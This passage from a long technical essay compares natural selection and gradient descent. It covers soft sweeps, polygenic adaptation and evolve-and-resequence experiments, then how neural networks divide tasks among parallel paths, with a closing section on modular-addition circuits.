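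Feder and colleagues also cited more direct evidence from a resistance mutation called K103N, which changes one building block of a viral protein. Either of two DNA changes can produce it. In 7 of 17 patients who developed the mutation, both versions were present together. Recombination cannot turn one version into the other, so the mutation must have arisen at least twice in each of those 7 patients. This method can't detect cases where the same DNA change happened twice, so the mutation may have arisen more than once in other patients too.

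Johri and colleagues accepted that several resistance mutations can arise in one patient, and they considered viruses such as HIV the most likely place to find soft sweeps. But they objected to the definition Feder and colleagues had used in their 2021 simulations, under which a sweep was soft if the resistance variants together reached 50% by generation 30 and at least two of them were above 5%. When Johri and colleagues continued the simulations to generation 60, an appreciable fraction of these sweeps ended with a single variant at high frequency. This happened even when the variants were equally fit, and more often when they were not.

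They also questioned how much of the spread was due to selection. If x is the frequency of a beneficial variant and μ is the rate at which mutation creates it, then

change in x per generation = (μ + s × x) × (1 − x)

Selection begins to outweigh chance at a frequency of about 5/(N × s), where it adds about 5/N to that frequency per generation. If N × μ is 10, mutation adds 10/N, twice as much. Several variants then become common largely because mutation keeps producing them.

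The early drugs therefore produced resistance from several origins in at least some patients, though those origins may not all have persisted. Williams and Pennings (2020), in *Drug Resistance Evolution in HIV in the Late 1990s*, followed 118 patients and found soft sweeps, hard sweeps, and sweeps that softened or hardened over time.

### Height and ancient DNA

Small shifts at many loci are even easier to confuse with something else. Geneticists had reported that alleles for greater height were more common in some human populations than in others, and took this as evidence of polygenic adaptation. No single allele differed much in frequency, so the evidence came from adding up the differences.

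Such sums are sensitive to population structure, meaning that groups differ in ancestry and often in environment too. If northerners are taller because of their diet, any allele that happens to be more common in the north will seem to increase height slightly. Suppose that at each of 1,000 loci, one allele is two percentage points more common in the north, and a study overestimates the effect of each copy by 0.1 millimetres. Since everyone has two copies of each locus, the study would predict a genetic height difference of 4 millimetres that does not exist. The error at each locus is too small to notice, but the errors add up because they all have the same direction.

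Two 2019 analyses, one by Jeremy Berg and colleagues and one by Mashaal Sohail and colleagues, controlled better for population structure and found a much weaker height signal. *Genetic redundancy fuels polygenic adaptation in Drosophila* (Barghi, Tobler and colleagues, 2019) cites both as suggesting that structure explains the earlier signal better than selection does. Many loci could still affect height today, even if selection never shifted them together.

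Ancient DNA lets researchers follow allele frequencies through time. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026), Akbari, Perry and colleagues analysed DNA from 15,836 people from Europe and the Near East, spanning 18,000 years. They first predicted each variant's frequency from people's genetic similarity to one another, which accounts for migration and mixing. They then tested whether knowing when people lived improved the prediction, as it should if selection kept pushing the frequency in one direction.

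Akbari and colleagues found 479 loci with a probability of selection above 99%. The median selection coefficient was 0.86%, excluding a group of immune genes called the HLA region. If each copy of an allele has that advantage, its frequency can rise from 5% to about 50% in 350 generations, or roughly 10,000 years, which is still well short of fixation. They cite earlier work showing that classic hard sweeps to fixation were rare over the long course of human evolution, and contrast this with the many alleles that selection has affected in the last 10,000 years.

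Their results also show why controlling for population structure matters. Five earlier scans had reported 38 loci outside the HLA region, but 20 did not replicate, in most cases apparently because population mixing had produced the signal. The new test also needed calibration, because its raw statistics were 4.75 times as large as expected under a standard neutral baseline. Akbari and colleagues set their threshold using variants that affect traits in living people, and checked it in simulations with and without selection. The method identifies alleles whose frequency changed in a consistent direction, but it does not show whether other alleles could have produced the same adaptation.

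### Ten populations with the same founders

Barghi and colleagues tested for such alternatives in the laboratory. They set up ten populations of 1,000 fruit flies each from the same 202 family lines, this time using *Drosophila simulans*. All ten lived in a new, hot environment that alternated between 18 and 28 °C every twelve hours. The researchers sequenced DNA from each population every ten generations.

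Over 60 generations, about 52,000 variable positions changed in frequency more than expected from drift alone. Many had changed only because they were close to a selected mutation, so Barghi and colleagues grouped positions whose frequencies had moved together across populations and generations. They treated each of the resulting 99 blocks of DNA as one selected allele, and confirmed 95 of them by sequencing individual chromosomes. The average selection coefficient was 5.9%, strong enough that you might expect the same alleles to spread in every population.

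Different sets of alleles rose in different populations. In each population, about 53 of the 99 alleles rose by at least ten percentage points. Most alleles rose that much in four to six of the ten populations, and only one did so in all ten. Yet the populations had changed in similar ways. Their flies laid more eggs than the ancestral flies did in the same heat, and the females had less body fat and a higher metabolic rate. Barghi and colleagues found no significant differences among the ten populations in any of these traits.

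Chance could explain some of the variation between populations, since each had an effective size below 300 and many of the alleles began rare. Barghi and colleagues therefore simulated 99 alleles that spread independently, using the starting frequencies and selection coefficients from the experiment. Most of the simulated alleles rose in seven to nine populations. Simulations in which the alleles were interchangeable, or contributed to a trait with a best value, came much closer to the real pattern. The alleles do not seem to have been fully interchangeable, though. If each population had drawn 53 of the 99 at random, two populations would have shared about 28, but the real populations were more alike than that.

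Schlötterer (2023) adds in *How predictable is adaptation from standing genetic variation* that the populations did not fully converge. A later study found that differences in egg-laying among them lasted for at least 20 generations. Barghi and colleagues inferred redundancy by comparing populations, without disabling any of the alleles. The comparison suggests that evolution could reach similar traits through different sets of alleles, but it does not show that a population could lose some of its alleles afterwards and keep the trait, as it could if it had a working backup.

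The result also depended heavily on the founders. Barghi and colleagues' flies came from Florida. When researchers repeated the hot regime with founders from Portugal, a small number of strongly selected loci responded, and they were mostly the same loci in every population. The Portuguese founders also responded in a highly parallel way in a cold regime. Schlötterer reports that they had less genetic variation than the Florida flies, and that their neighbouring alleles were more often inherited together in long blocks. The researchers thought the blocks were the more likely explanation.

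In *Highly Parallel Genomic Selection Response in Replicated Drosophila melanogaster Populations*, Burny, Nolte and colleagues (2021) founded ten populations from only two inbred strains and kept them at 29 °C. After 20 generations, the same regions of the genome had responded strongly in all ten. With only two founding genotypes, every favoured allele began at a substantial frequency, so few were lost by chance, and each population had fewer alternative ways to adapt. The number of routes that evolution uses therefore depends on the variation available at the start, as well as on the trait and the environment.

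How similar the outcomes look also depends on the level of description. Schlötterer describes an experiment in which 115 populations of *E. coli*, all founded from a single clone, adapted to heat. Mutations repeatedly affected the same biochemical pathways, but in different genes and almost never at the same DNA position.

### Lessons for method

An observation can support one process over another only if the two predict something different. Several common haplotypes are weak evidence for a soft sweep, because recombination and population history can produce them too. Two different DNA changes behind the same resistance mutation are strong evidence of separate origins. Researchers who simulate a favoured process and find that it fits also need to simulate the alternatives just as carefully.

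Sampling a population too early or too late can change the answer. Midway through a sweep, the population may contain several variants of which only one will last. After the sweep, the evidence fades. *Detecting positive selection in the genome* (2017) estimates that haplotype patterns from a sweep last only about 0.01 × N generations, where N is the effective population size. For humans, whose long-term effective size is commonly estimated at 10,000, that is 100 generations, or roughly 3,000 years. Mutation and recombination also create new haplotypes over time, so an old hard sweep can come to resemble a soft one.

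Replicates add information that no single outcome contains. The ten populations in Barghi and colleagues' experiment showed that adapting to heat did not require many of the alleles that rose in any one of them. Anyone who studied just one population would have seen about 53 alleles rising and could have taken them for 53 independent sweeps, each necessary for life in the heat.

Researchers who train neural networks can obtain both kinds of evidence far more easily than geneticists can. They can save copies of the weights throughout training and repeat it from different random starting weights. For simple networks, they can also write down exactly how quickly each parallel path grows.

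## How gradient descent divides a task among parallel paths

Natural selection and gradient descent follow equations of the same form. The genetic one is the Lande equation, which Russell Lande published in the 1970s:

change in average traits = genetic covariance × fitness gradient

The fitness gradient is how much relative fitness rises when each trait increases by one unit. The genetic covariance measures how much each trait varies within the population and how much the traits vary together. If a trait has a variance of 4 and a fitness gradient of 0.05, its average rises by 0.2 per generation. A second trait that has no effect on fitness but a covariance of 2 with the first rises by 0.1. A trait that does not vary stays the same, even if changing it would improve fitness.

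*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (Frank, 2025) derives this from an accounting identity for how averages change. When only selection acts, the change in a trait's average is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which equals the trait's variance multiplied by the regression slope of fitness on the trait. As individuals become more alike, the slope approaches an ordinary gradient. Gradient descent also multiplies a gradient, in the simplest case by a step size. More elaborate optimisers use a preconditioner, a matrix that lengthens the step in some directions and shortens it in others. Lande's equation is therefore gradient ascent on fitness, with the covariance matrix of the traits as the preconditioner.

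Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's scheme can classify an algorithm without showing whether any population could evolve that way. Grimmer proves that, for asexual populations, gradient descent faithfully simulates evolution if the programmer adds random noise of the right size. The noise represents genetic drift and depends on the mutation rate and on changes in the population's variance. Adam, an optimiser that most language model developers use in some form, needs a change to its momentum term to do the same.

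The equation describes how an average changes, and the same change can come from one locus or from a thousand. To find out how a network divides a task among its components, you need equations for the components.

### Where the likeness fails

In Lande's equation, the preconditioner comes from differences among individuals in a population, so evolution stalls wherever they do not differ. Training usually updates a single network, so the network's designers choose the preconditioner instead, and gradient descent moves every weight with a nonzero gradient.

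Ordinary training also has no recombination. Grimmer's derivation covers asexual organisms, which inherit their genome intact. In the redundant-locus model of Höllinger and colleagues, individuals got their spare mutations through recombination, but a network does not need it because it contains all its paths from the start.

Gradient descent computes a separate slope for every weight at every step, so a weak path that reduces the loss slightly also grows slightly. A stronger path can stop that growth if it has already removed the error. Natural selection acts on whole individuals instead, so neutral alleles can spread alongside useful ones. Random drift can also eliminate a slightly useful allele, but it cannot eliminate a weak path in a network.

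Random starting weights are loosely like standing genetic variation. Before training, a wide network contains many components, some of which happen to push the output slightly in the right direction. Training strengthens these components, much as selection spreads existing alleles, and no mutation adds new components later. But gradient descent also changes what each component does, while selection changes only how common an allele is.

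### The race between parallel paths

One example is a network that has to multiply its input by a target number, here 1. It has several parallel paths, each a chain of L layers with one weight per layer. A path's strength, s, is the product of its weights. (In the genetic models, L was the number of loci and s the selection coefficient.) The network adds the outputs of its paths, so its error, e, is the target minus the sum of the strengths.

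Suppose that each path's weights are balanced, meaning that they all have the same value, a. Then s = a^L. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope for one weight is −e times the product of the other L − 1 weights. With very small steps, each weight therefore changes at the rate

growth of a = e × a^(L−1)

All L weights in the path grow together, and each one's growth raises the product by a further factor of a^(L−1):

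growth of s = L × a^(L−1) × a^(L−1) × e = L × s^(2−2/L) × e

*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) derived this law for networks with full weight matrices. *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares the effect to momentum because small components move slowly and large ones move quickly.

The error is the same for every path, and only the factor L × s^(2−2/L) differs. This factor determines how strongly each path responds to the error, just as the covariance in Lande's equation determines how strongly each trait responds to selection.

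The table shows how two paths divide a target of 1 when one starts twice as strong as the other.

| Layers | Growth of s | Start at 0.02 and 0.01 | Start at 0.0002 and 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e | 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.500 and 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 × s × e | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 and 0.33 |
| 3 | 3 × s^(4/3) × e | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.994 and 0.006 |
| 4 | 4 × s^(3/2) × e | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.999 and 0.001 |

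With one layer, both paths grow at the same speed, so the initial gap of 0.01 remains, but it hardly matters once both paths are near 0.5. With two layers, both grow by the same percentage, so their ratio stays at 2 to 1. With three or more, the stronger path grows by a larger percentage, so the ratio increases.

For more than two layers, the difference between the two paths' values of 1/s^(1−2/L) stays constant. With four layers and starting strengths of 0.01 and 0.02, it is 1/√0.01 − 1/√0.02, or 2.93. The only two strengths that add up to 1 and give this difference are 0.936 and 0.064. Greater depth concentrates the task further, but only up to a limit. As L increases, the exponent in the growth law approaches 2, and the split from the same starting strengths approaches 0.98 and 0.02.

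The starting scale has a large effect at three and four layers. When both paths start a hundred times weaker, they have much further to grow, and the ratio of the stronger path to the weaker one increases throughout that growth.

The two-layer case has the same form as the redundant-locus model, with path strength in place of mutation frequency and error in place of the vulnerable share of the population. In both, competitors keep their initial ratio. The preconditioners also match, since a rare allele's variance is proportional to its frequency and a two-layer path's response is proportional to its strength. This comparison is an inference from the two sets of equations, not a finding from either literature. It does not hold at other depths, because one-layer paths even out an initial inequality and deeper paths amplify it. The genetic thresholds for the background mutation rate also do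 not apply to networks, because a network's initial inequality comes from random starting weights.

None of these splits gives the network a spare path. The strengths add up to the target, so with a split of 0.67 and 0.33, removing the stronger path eliminates two thirds of the output. Once the paths together reach the target, the error is zero and gradient descent stops strengthening them. A behaviour that needs only part of the output can still survive the removal of a path. If an output of 0.3 is enough, either path is sufficient in the two-layer network, but only the stronger one is in the four-layer network.

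### Winner-takes-all learning

In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied the race between the paths in larger linear networks, where each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. The task in these networks breaks down into independent patterns that link inputs to outputs, and each pattern has its own target strength and its own race.

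In one study, networks with two paths and 1,000 units per hidden layer learned to associate eight items with 15 properties. With two layers of weights, the paths shared each pattern in the data more or less evenly. With three or four layers, the shares were visibly unequal, and with seven, the strongest patterns were almost entirely in one path or the other. Which path took a given pattern depended on the random starting weights, so retraining from new ones could put it in the other path. The same trend appeared in networks with added ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, or tanh units, which level off at high and low values.

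In their theory, infinitely wide paths start identical and share every pattern evenly, whatever the depth. Finite width leaves small random differences, which depth amplifies. In the simple race above, with four layers and starting strengths of 0.0102 and 0.01, the path with the 2% lead ends at 0.53. If both paths start a hundred times weaker, the path with the same 2% lead ends at 0.78.

Even a temporary disadvantage early in training has a similar effect. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) modelled an animal with one eye covered early in life by giving a network two paths and impairing one of them at the start of training. The other path took over more of the feature, and the effect became stronger as the depth increased from 2 to 13.

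Paths of different depths grow at different rates even when they start at the same strength. Under the growth law, a three-layer path at a strength of 0.0001 grows about 14 times as fast as a seven-layer path at the same strength. A shorter path will therefore often remove the error before a longer one has begun to grow.

Weights that belong to several paths have the further advantage of learning faster. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed gated linear networks, in which switches turn paths on or off depending on the input. One of their networks had seven sources of input and seven outputs, connected through a common hidden layer. They trained each source with only four of the outputs, which made 28 tasks. The weights in the common layer took part in all 28, while those of any one source or output took part in only four. The common weights therefore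 learned faster and ended up stronger by a factor of about √7. The network also handled the 21 combinations it had never trained on.

Saxe and colleagues describe this as a bias towards shared representations. Like the race between identical paths, it reduces the number of mechanisms, but it does so by making one component serve many tasks. Removing that component would then impair performance on all of them. This may partly explain why the parameters Kum and colleagues deleted to remove coding ability also mattered for school mathematics, though their experiment did not test this explanation.

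### Large steps spread the task again

The equations so far assume steps so small that training follows a smooth curve. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that larger steps can reverse the outcome.

The reason is sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction. Near a minimum, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum in that direction by 1 − step size × sharpness. If step size × sharpness is more than 2, every step overshoots and lands further from the minimum than it started. Gradient descent can therefore settle only in minima whose sharpness is below 2 divided by the step size.

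For balanced paths that together reach the target, Kim and Lee find

sharpness = L × (sum of s^(2−2/L) over all paths)

If one path with L layers carries a target of 1, the sharpness is L. Splitting the target equally among H paths multiplies the sharpness by H^(2/L−1), which lowers it when L is more than 2. With four layers and two paths, the sharpness falls from 4 to 2.83. A step size of 0.6 is then too large for the single-path solution, which is stable only below 0.5, but small enough for the equal split, which is stable up to 0.71.

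Kim and Lee trained networks with two paths of 20 layers each. With small steps, one path ended up fitting the whole target. With larger steps, one path again dominated at first, but as it approached the target, the sharpness passed the limit. The output then oscillated around the target, and strength moved to the other path until the sharpness fell back to the limit.

The oscillation shifts strength from the stronger path to the weaker one because it affects them unequally. Each step changes a weight by a percentage proportional to a^(L−2), so with more than two layers, the stronger path's weights swing more. Suppose they rise by 10% and then fall by 10%, while the weaker path's weights rise and fall by 1%. The stronger path's weights end 1% below where they started, and the weaker path's end only 0.01% below. The output is now a little too low on average, so further steps raise both paths,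 but they don't fully restore the stronger one. With two layers, both paths swing by the same percentage, so even large steps leave the ratio between them unchanged.

Early in training, the ratio of two paths' growth rates is the ratio of their strengths to the power 2 − 2/L. Kim and Lee give the exponent as L − 1, but their appendix derives that exponent for a, the weight in a single layer, and Shi and colleagues' equations agree with the appendix. If one four-layer path is twice as strong as another, it grows 2.8 times as fast, not 8 times as an exponent of L − 1 would imply. The sharpness results use the correct exponent, so this error does not affect them.

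A step size only slightly above the threshold spreads a pattern only partially across the paths, because the spreading stops as soon as the solution is stable. A step size that is too large can push the dominant path's strength below zero, after which the analysis no longer applies. Whether a pattern spreads also depends on its target strength. With four layers, a pattern with a target strength of 0.25 has a single-path sharpness of only 0.5, compared with 4 for a pattern of strength 1, so a step size of 0.6 would spread the strong pattern and leave the weak one in a single path.

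Kim and Lee prove that imbalance shrinks near the equal split, assuming the sharpness stays close to its limit. They do not prove that training always gets there from a single-path solution, although it did in their simulations. They also saw a three-layer network with tanh units change from one dominant path to an even split.

### Weight decay and dropout

Developers often add rules to training that penalise some solutions more than others. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is equivalent to a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. A balanced path of strength s has L weights of size s^(1/L), so its penalty is

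L × s^(2/L)

*Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) shows that balanced weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given product, which is why they are the right case to consider. For example, the weights 1 and 1 have the same product as 10 and 0.1, but their squares add up to 2 instead of about 100.

The table compares one path that carries a target of 1 with two paths that carry 0.5 each.

| Layers | Penalty, one path | Penalty, two equal paths | Sharpness, one path | Sharpness, two equal paths |
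|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 | 3 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 4 | 2.83 |

Weight decay spreads the task across paths when they have one layer, doesn't affect the split when they have two, and concentrates the task in fewer paths when they have more. Dividing a target among H equal paths of L layers multiplies the weight decay penalty by H^(1−2/L) and divides the sharpness by the same factor, so with more than two layers, it increases the penalty and reduces the sharpness.

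Weight decay acts throughout training, though usually weakly, while the limit on sharpness has no effect until training reaches it. If the step size is too large for a single-path solution, gradient descent should not settle there, however small the solution's weight-decay penalty is. With smaller steps, nothing opposes weight decay, and it adds to the concentration that the race between paths has already produced.

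Dropout spreads a task more directly. At every training step it switches off randomly chosen hidden units and scales up the others to compensate. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, recall that its inventors took the idea from sexual reproduction, in which genes must work in changing combinations. Dropout is the closest thing to recombination in neural network training, although it recombines parts of one network rather than of two parents.

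Mianjy and colleagues calculated its effect in linear networks with one hidden layer, where each hidden unit forms a path of two layers. Suppose that dropout keeps each unit with probability q and divides the output of the units it keeps by q. A path of strength s then contributes s/q with probability q and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is still s, but the contribution now has a variance of s² × (1 − q)/q. Since the units drop out independently, their variances add up:

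average loss = ordinary loss + (1 − q)/q × (sum of s² over all paths)

With q = 0.8, dropout adds 0.25 to the loss for a single path of strength 1, but only 0.025 in total for ten paths of strength 0.1. Mianjy and colleagues prove that all hidden units have equal strength in every solution with the lowest possible loss. Two-layer paths are the case where depth, weight decay and large steps all leave the ratio unchanged, so dropout alone can determine the split.

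However, dropout penalises dependence on single units. A mechanism of a hundred units loses only a few of them at any step, so its total output hardly varies. Dropout therefore creates much less pressure to build a second mechanism than to spread the first over more units. Many developers of large language models also train without dropout.

### Starting weights

The race above assumed balanced weights. If they are unbalanced, a path's strength is a poor guide to how fast it will grow. For a path with an input weight v and an output weight w,

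growth of s = (v² + w²) × e = √(4s² + d²) × e

where d = w² − v² is the imbalance, which stays constant during training with small steps. When d is zero, this is the two-layer law from before. When d is large, the path grows quickly even if its strength is close to zero.

If one path starts with an output weight of 1 and an input weight of 0, its strength is 0. If a second, balanced path starts with a strength of 0.01, the equation gives final strengths of 0.96 for the first path and 0.04 for the second. A researcher who measured only the paths' outputs at the start of training would have expected the second path to end up stronger.

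*A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee et al., 2025) uses this effect to explain when one unit learns a feature alone. If the faster path finishes learning before the slower one would start, the slower one never starts, because no error remains. In a network with two hidden units, this outcome became more likely as the faster path became more unbalanced, but increasing the imbalance of the slower path counteracted it.

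Earlier work had found that networks with sigmoid-shaped units, which level off at both ends, tended to learn each feature in a single unit, while ReLU networks spread features over several. Jarvis and colleagues called into question whether the activation function explains this difference. By choosing the starting weights, they made a ReLU network concentrate its features and a sigmoidal network spread them. Two networks with the same architecture and training data can therefore differ in how many units carry a feature just because their weights started at different scales.

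### When one feature removes the error

The paths in these examples all compute the same thing. A network can also solve a task by using different features of its input, and those features could support two quite different mechanisms.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a process that often prevents a network from learning redundant features. If one feature is present in most examples of a class and another in fewer, the network learns the common one first. Its predictions then become accurate on the examples that contain both, so those examples produce little gradient for the rarer feature.

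The effect can be strong with the standard loss for classification. For two classes, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the network's margin in favour of the right answer. This factor is 0.5 when the margin is zero and 0.0067, about 75 times smaller, when the margin is 5. The factor never reaches zero, so the second feature can keep growing, but very slowly.

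*Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with points on a plane. A ReLU network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes whose arrangement suggested a curved boundary. In one version of the data, the network used both coordinates. In the other, the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes by their horizontal coordinate alone, and the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training did not change this, nor did weight decay, dropout or the Adam optimiser.

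The network in the second version had almost no error left to drive it to learn a backup, even though it had plenty of units and a second informative coordinate. A backup is more likely to form when the first mechanism fails on some examples, because those examples keep producing a gradient. The backup may then also work on examples that the first mechanism already handles.

### From simple networks to language models

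Linear networks are much simpler than language models, but some of their behaviour appears in more realistic networks. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) found that deep linear networks go through long plateaus followed by sudden improvements, as nonlinear networks do. Saxe and colleagues used a gated linear network with four paths to predict how a ReLU network learns XOR, a task that no linear network can solve. The prediction closely matched the simulations. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) develops this correspondence between ReLU networks and gated linear ones. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) reports that the weight decay penalty in ReLU networks of depth L scales with the same power, 2/L, as in linear ones.

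In a transformer, it is unclear what to count as L, because the residual stream lets a signal bypass any layer. A model with 50 layers therefore contains many short paths as well as long ones. Each MLP neuron reads from the residual stream with one set of weights and writes to it with another, which makes it roughly a two-layer path. By the equations above, neurons that do the same job would then keep whatever ratio they started with. An attention head also has one matrix for reading content and one for writing it, but two further matrices determine which token it attends to. Heads may therefore behave more like deeper paths and concentrate a task more. These are guesses based on the model's structure, and interactions among thousands of heads and neurons could easily make them wrong.

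The optimiser could matter more than depth. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with large and small gradients get updates of more similar size. In an idealised version, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, so the gap between two paths' weights stays constant while both grow. For four-layer paths that start at strengths of 0.02 and 0.01, this gives a final split of 0.57 and 0.43, compared with 0.94 and 0.06 under plain gradient descent. Real Adam lies between the two, because its running averages lag behind gradients that grow quickly.

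If this calculation is roughly right, winner-takes-all learning between identical paths should be weaker in language models than the theory of plain gradient descent predicts. This does not mean that Adam builds backups, because the outputs of the two paths still add up to the target, and in the points-on-a-plane experiment Adam did not lead the network to use the second coordinate.

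## Behaviours watched while they form in training

The equations for parallel paths predict that one path will often take over a task. Researchers have checked what happens in practice by following networks through training and counting the mechanisms that arose, most thoroughly for modular addition, a task small enough to work out by hand.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 is 2, because the count starts again after 12. Here 12 is the modulus, P. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, with a modulus of 113. They then worked out from its weights how it found the answers.

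The network places each number on a circle, adds the angles of the two inputs, and compares the total with the angle of every possible answer. Each circle has a frequency, k, and puts the number n at an angle of 360° × k × n/P. A possible answer c then gets the score

score of c = cos(360° × k × (a + b − c)/P)

On a 12-hour clock with a frequency of 1, the number 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 therefore gets the highest possible score, 1.

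With a single circle, nearby wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network solves this by adding up the scores from several circles with different frequencies, such as 1 and 5.

| Possible answer to 8 + 6 | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
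| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer, 2, a lead of only 0.13 over 1 and 3, and frequency 5 alone gives it the same lead over 7 and 9. Together, the two frequencies give it a lead of 1 over the closest wrong answer.

Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With a modulus of 113, one frequency alone gives the right answer a lead of about 0.0015 over the best wrong answer. If all five had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

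Large language models seem to use a related method for ordinary addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes it in Llama-3.1-8B. One of the model's circles repeats every 5 numbers, so 14 falls at the same point as 4, 9 and 19. Another repeats every 20, which separates these four numbers. But it places neighbouring numbers only 18° apart, compared with 72° on the first circle, so the first is better for separating 14 from 13 and 15.

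### Spares or parts of one method

According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), earlier researchers all reported a separate circuit for each frequency. By that count, Nanda and colleagues' network has five circuits that all favour the same answer, which sounds like redundancy.

Their ablations suggest that the network's confidence in the right answer depends on all five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the final scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm. But the loss measures confidence as well as accuracy. In the equal-weight version of the calculation, the right answer still scores highest after any one frequency is removed, although its lead shrinks from 2.4 to between 0.8 and 1.5. Someone who measured only accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that each frequency is redundant.

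McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the method to the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 has a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. There are 13 such numbers. If it also has a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Both remainders are needed to identify the number, so neither is redundant. The frequencies in a network are less strict, because each favours a group of answers without completely excluding the rest.

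McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies a network needs. If it draws them at random, a sufficient number m for a modulus of n is

m > [2 × ln n − 2 × ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where ρ is the required probability of success and δ × m is the required lead over every wrong answer. For ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and six for a modulus ten times as large. In experiments with trainable embeddings (the vectors that stand for the input numbers), the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Solutions with a single frequency are possible, but they were rare and appeared only at the edge of the range of training settings.

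Some networks have a stronger reason to use several circles, because each circle fails completely on some inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method of adding angles the Clock. They discovered another, the Pizza, in transformers whose attention they had fixed so that it no longer depended on the input. A Pizza circle takes the midpoint between the two input points and uses its direction to find the answer. Its score is

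Pizza score = |cos(180° × k × (a − b)/P)| × Clock score

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. For two inputs on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, the midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The pair 2 and 8 has the same midpoint but a different sum, so the midpoint on this circle does not distinguish the two sums.

Different frequencies put different pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the circle. In a Pizza network with a modulus of 59, accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three, which Zhong and colleagues describe as error correction by several imperfect copies of one algorithm. One circle can replace another on inputs that both handle, but it is necessary for inputs that only it can handle. A Clock network needed only three circles to reach 100%.

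The two algorithms can also operate side by side. As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored normal attention, networks switched from mostly Pizza to mostly Clock, and they suggest that networks near the boundary use some circles for Pizza and others for Clock. McCracken and colleagues regard the two algorithms as versions of the same abstract method, because individual neurons respond to the inputs in much the same way in both. Whether such a network has one mechanism or two therefore depends on how detailed the description is. For ablation, it matters more which inputs each circle can handle without the others.

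### How frequencies compete during training

Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tracked these frequencies in small networks trained on arithmetic modulo 59. Of the 29 distinct frequencies possible, only three to five survived training. A frequency was more likely to survive if it started strong (the correlation was 0.85) or if it had a large gradient early on. A simple classifier using these two measurements predicted with 83.8% accuracy which frequencies would survive.

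This resembles the race between parallel paths, but the losing frequencies differ from the winner in more than speed. Ding and colleagues found that some pairs of frequencies helped each other grow while others competed. When they gave two frequencies a large head start and set the rest almost to zero, the stronger of the two always survived, but training sometimes revived one of the near-zero frequencies instead of keeping the second. They also tested how many circles the task required. One circle could not solve it, two still had a high loss, and three brought the loss close to zero, so a network with five has more than the minimum.

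Networks with wider embeddings kept more frequencies, which Ding and colleagues call redundancy. This could make a network more robust, but they did not test whether the extra frequencies could replace lost ones.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 512-neuron network with a different architecture on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, but all 11 frequencies remained across the network.

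Their theory explains how both can happen. When the starting weights are small, each neuron learns almost independently of the others. Within a neuron, each frequency has a strength and a phase, which is where its wave begins. A frequency is aligned when its output phase is twice its input phase. Frequencies that start closer to alignment grow faster, and misaligned ones gradually rotate into place. Growth also speeds up as a frequency gets stronger, so one that starts strong and well aligned soon dominates its neuron. The starting weights differ between neurons, so different frequencies can dominate different neurons.

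The network then adds up the neurons' outputs. Each neuron contributes a signal for the right answer and a lot of noise that depends on the neuron's phase. When the phases are evenly spread, most of the noise cancels. He and colleagues prove that, in an idealised network with every frequency equally represented, two false peaks remain, at twice each input. For 8 + 6 with a modulus of 23, the right answer is 14 and the false peaks are at 16 and 12, each rising half as far above the rest as the peak at 14. For a fixed number of neurons, spreading them over all frequencies and phases gave the right answer its largest lead. All the frequencies are therefore useful, even though the network can usually still give the right answer after losing a few neurons.

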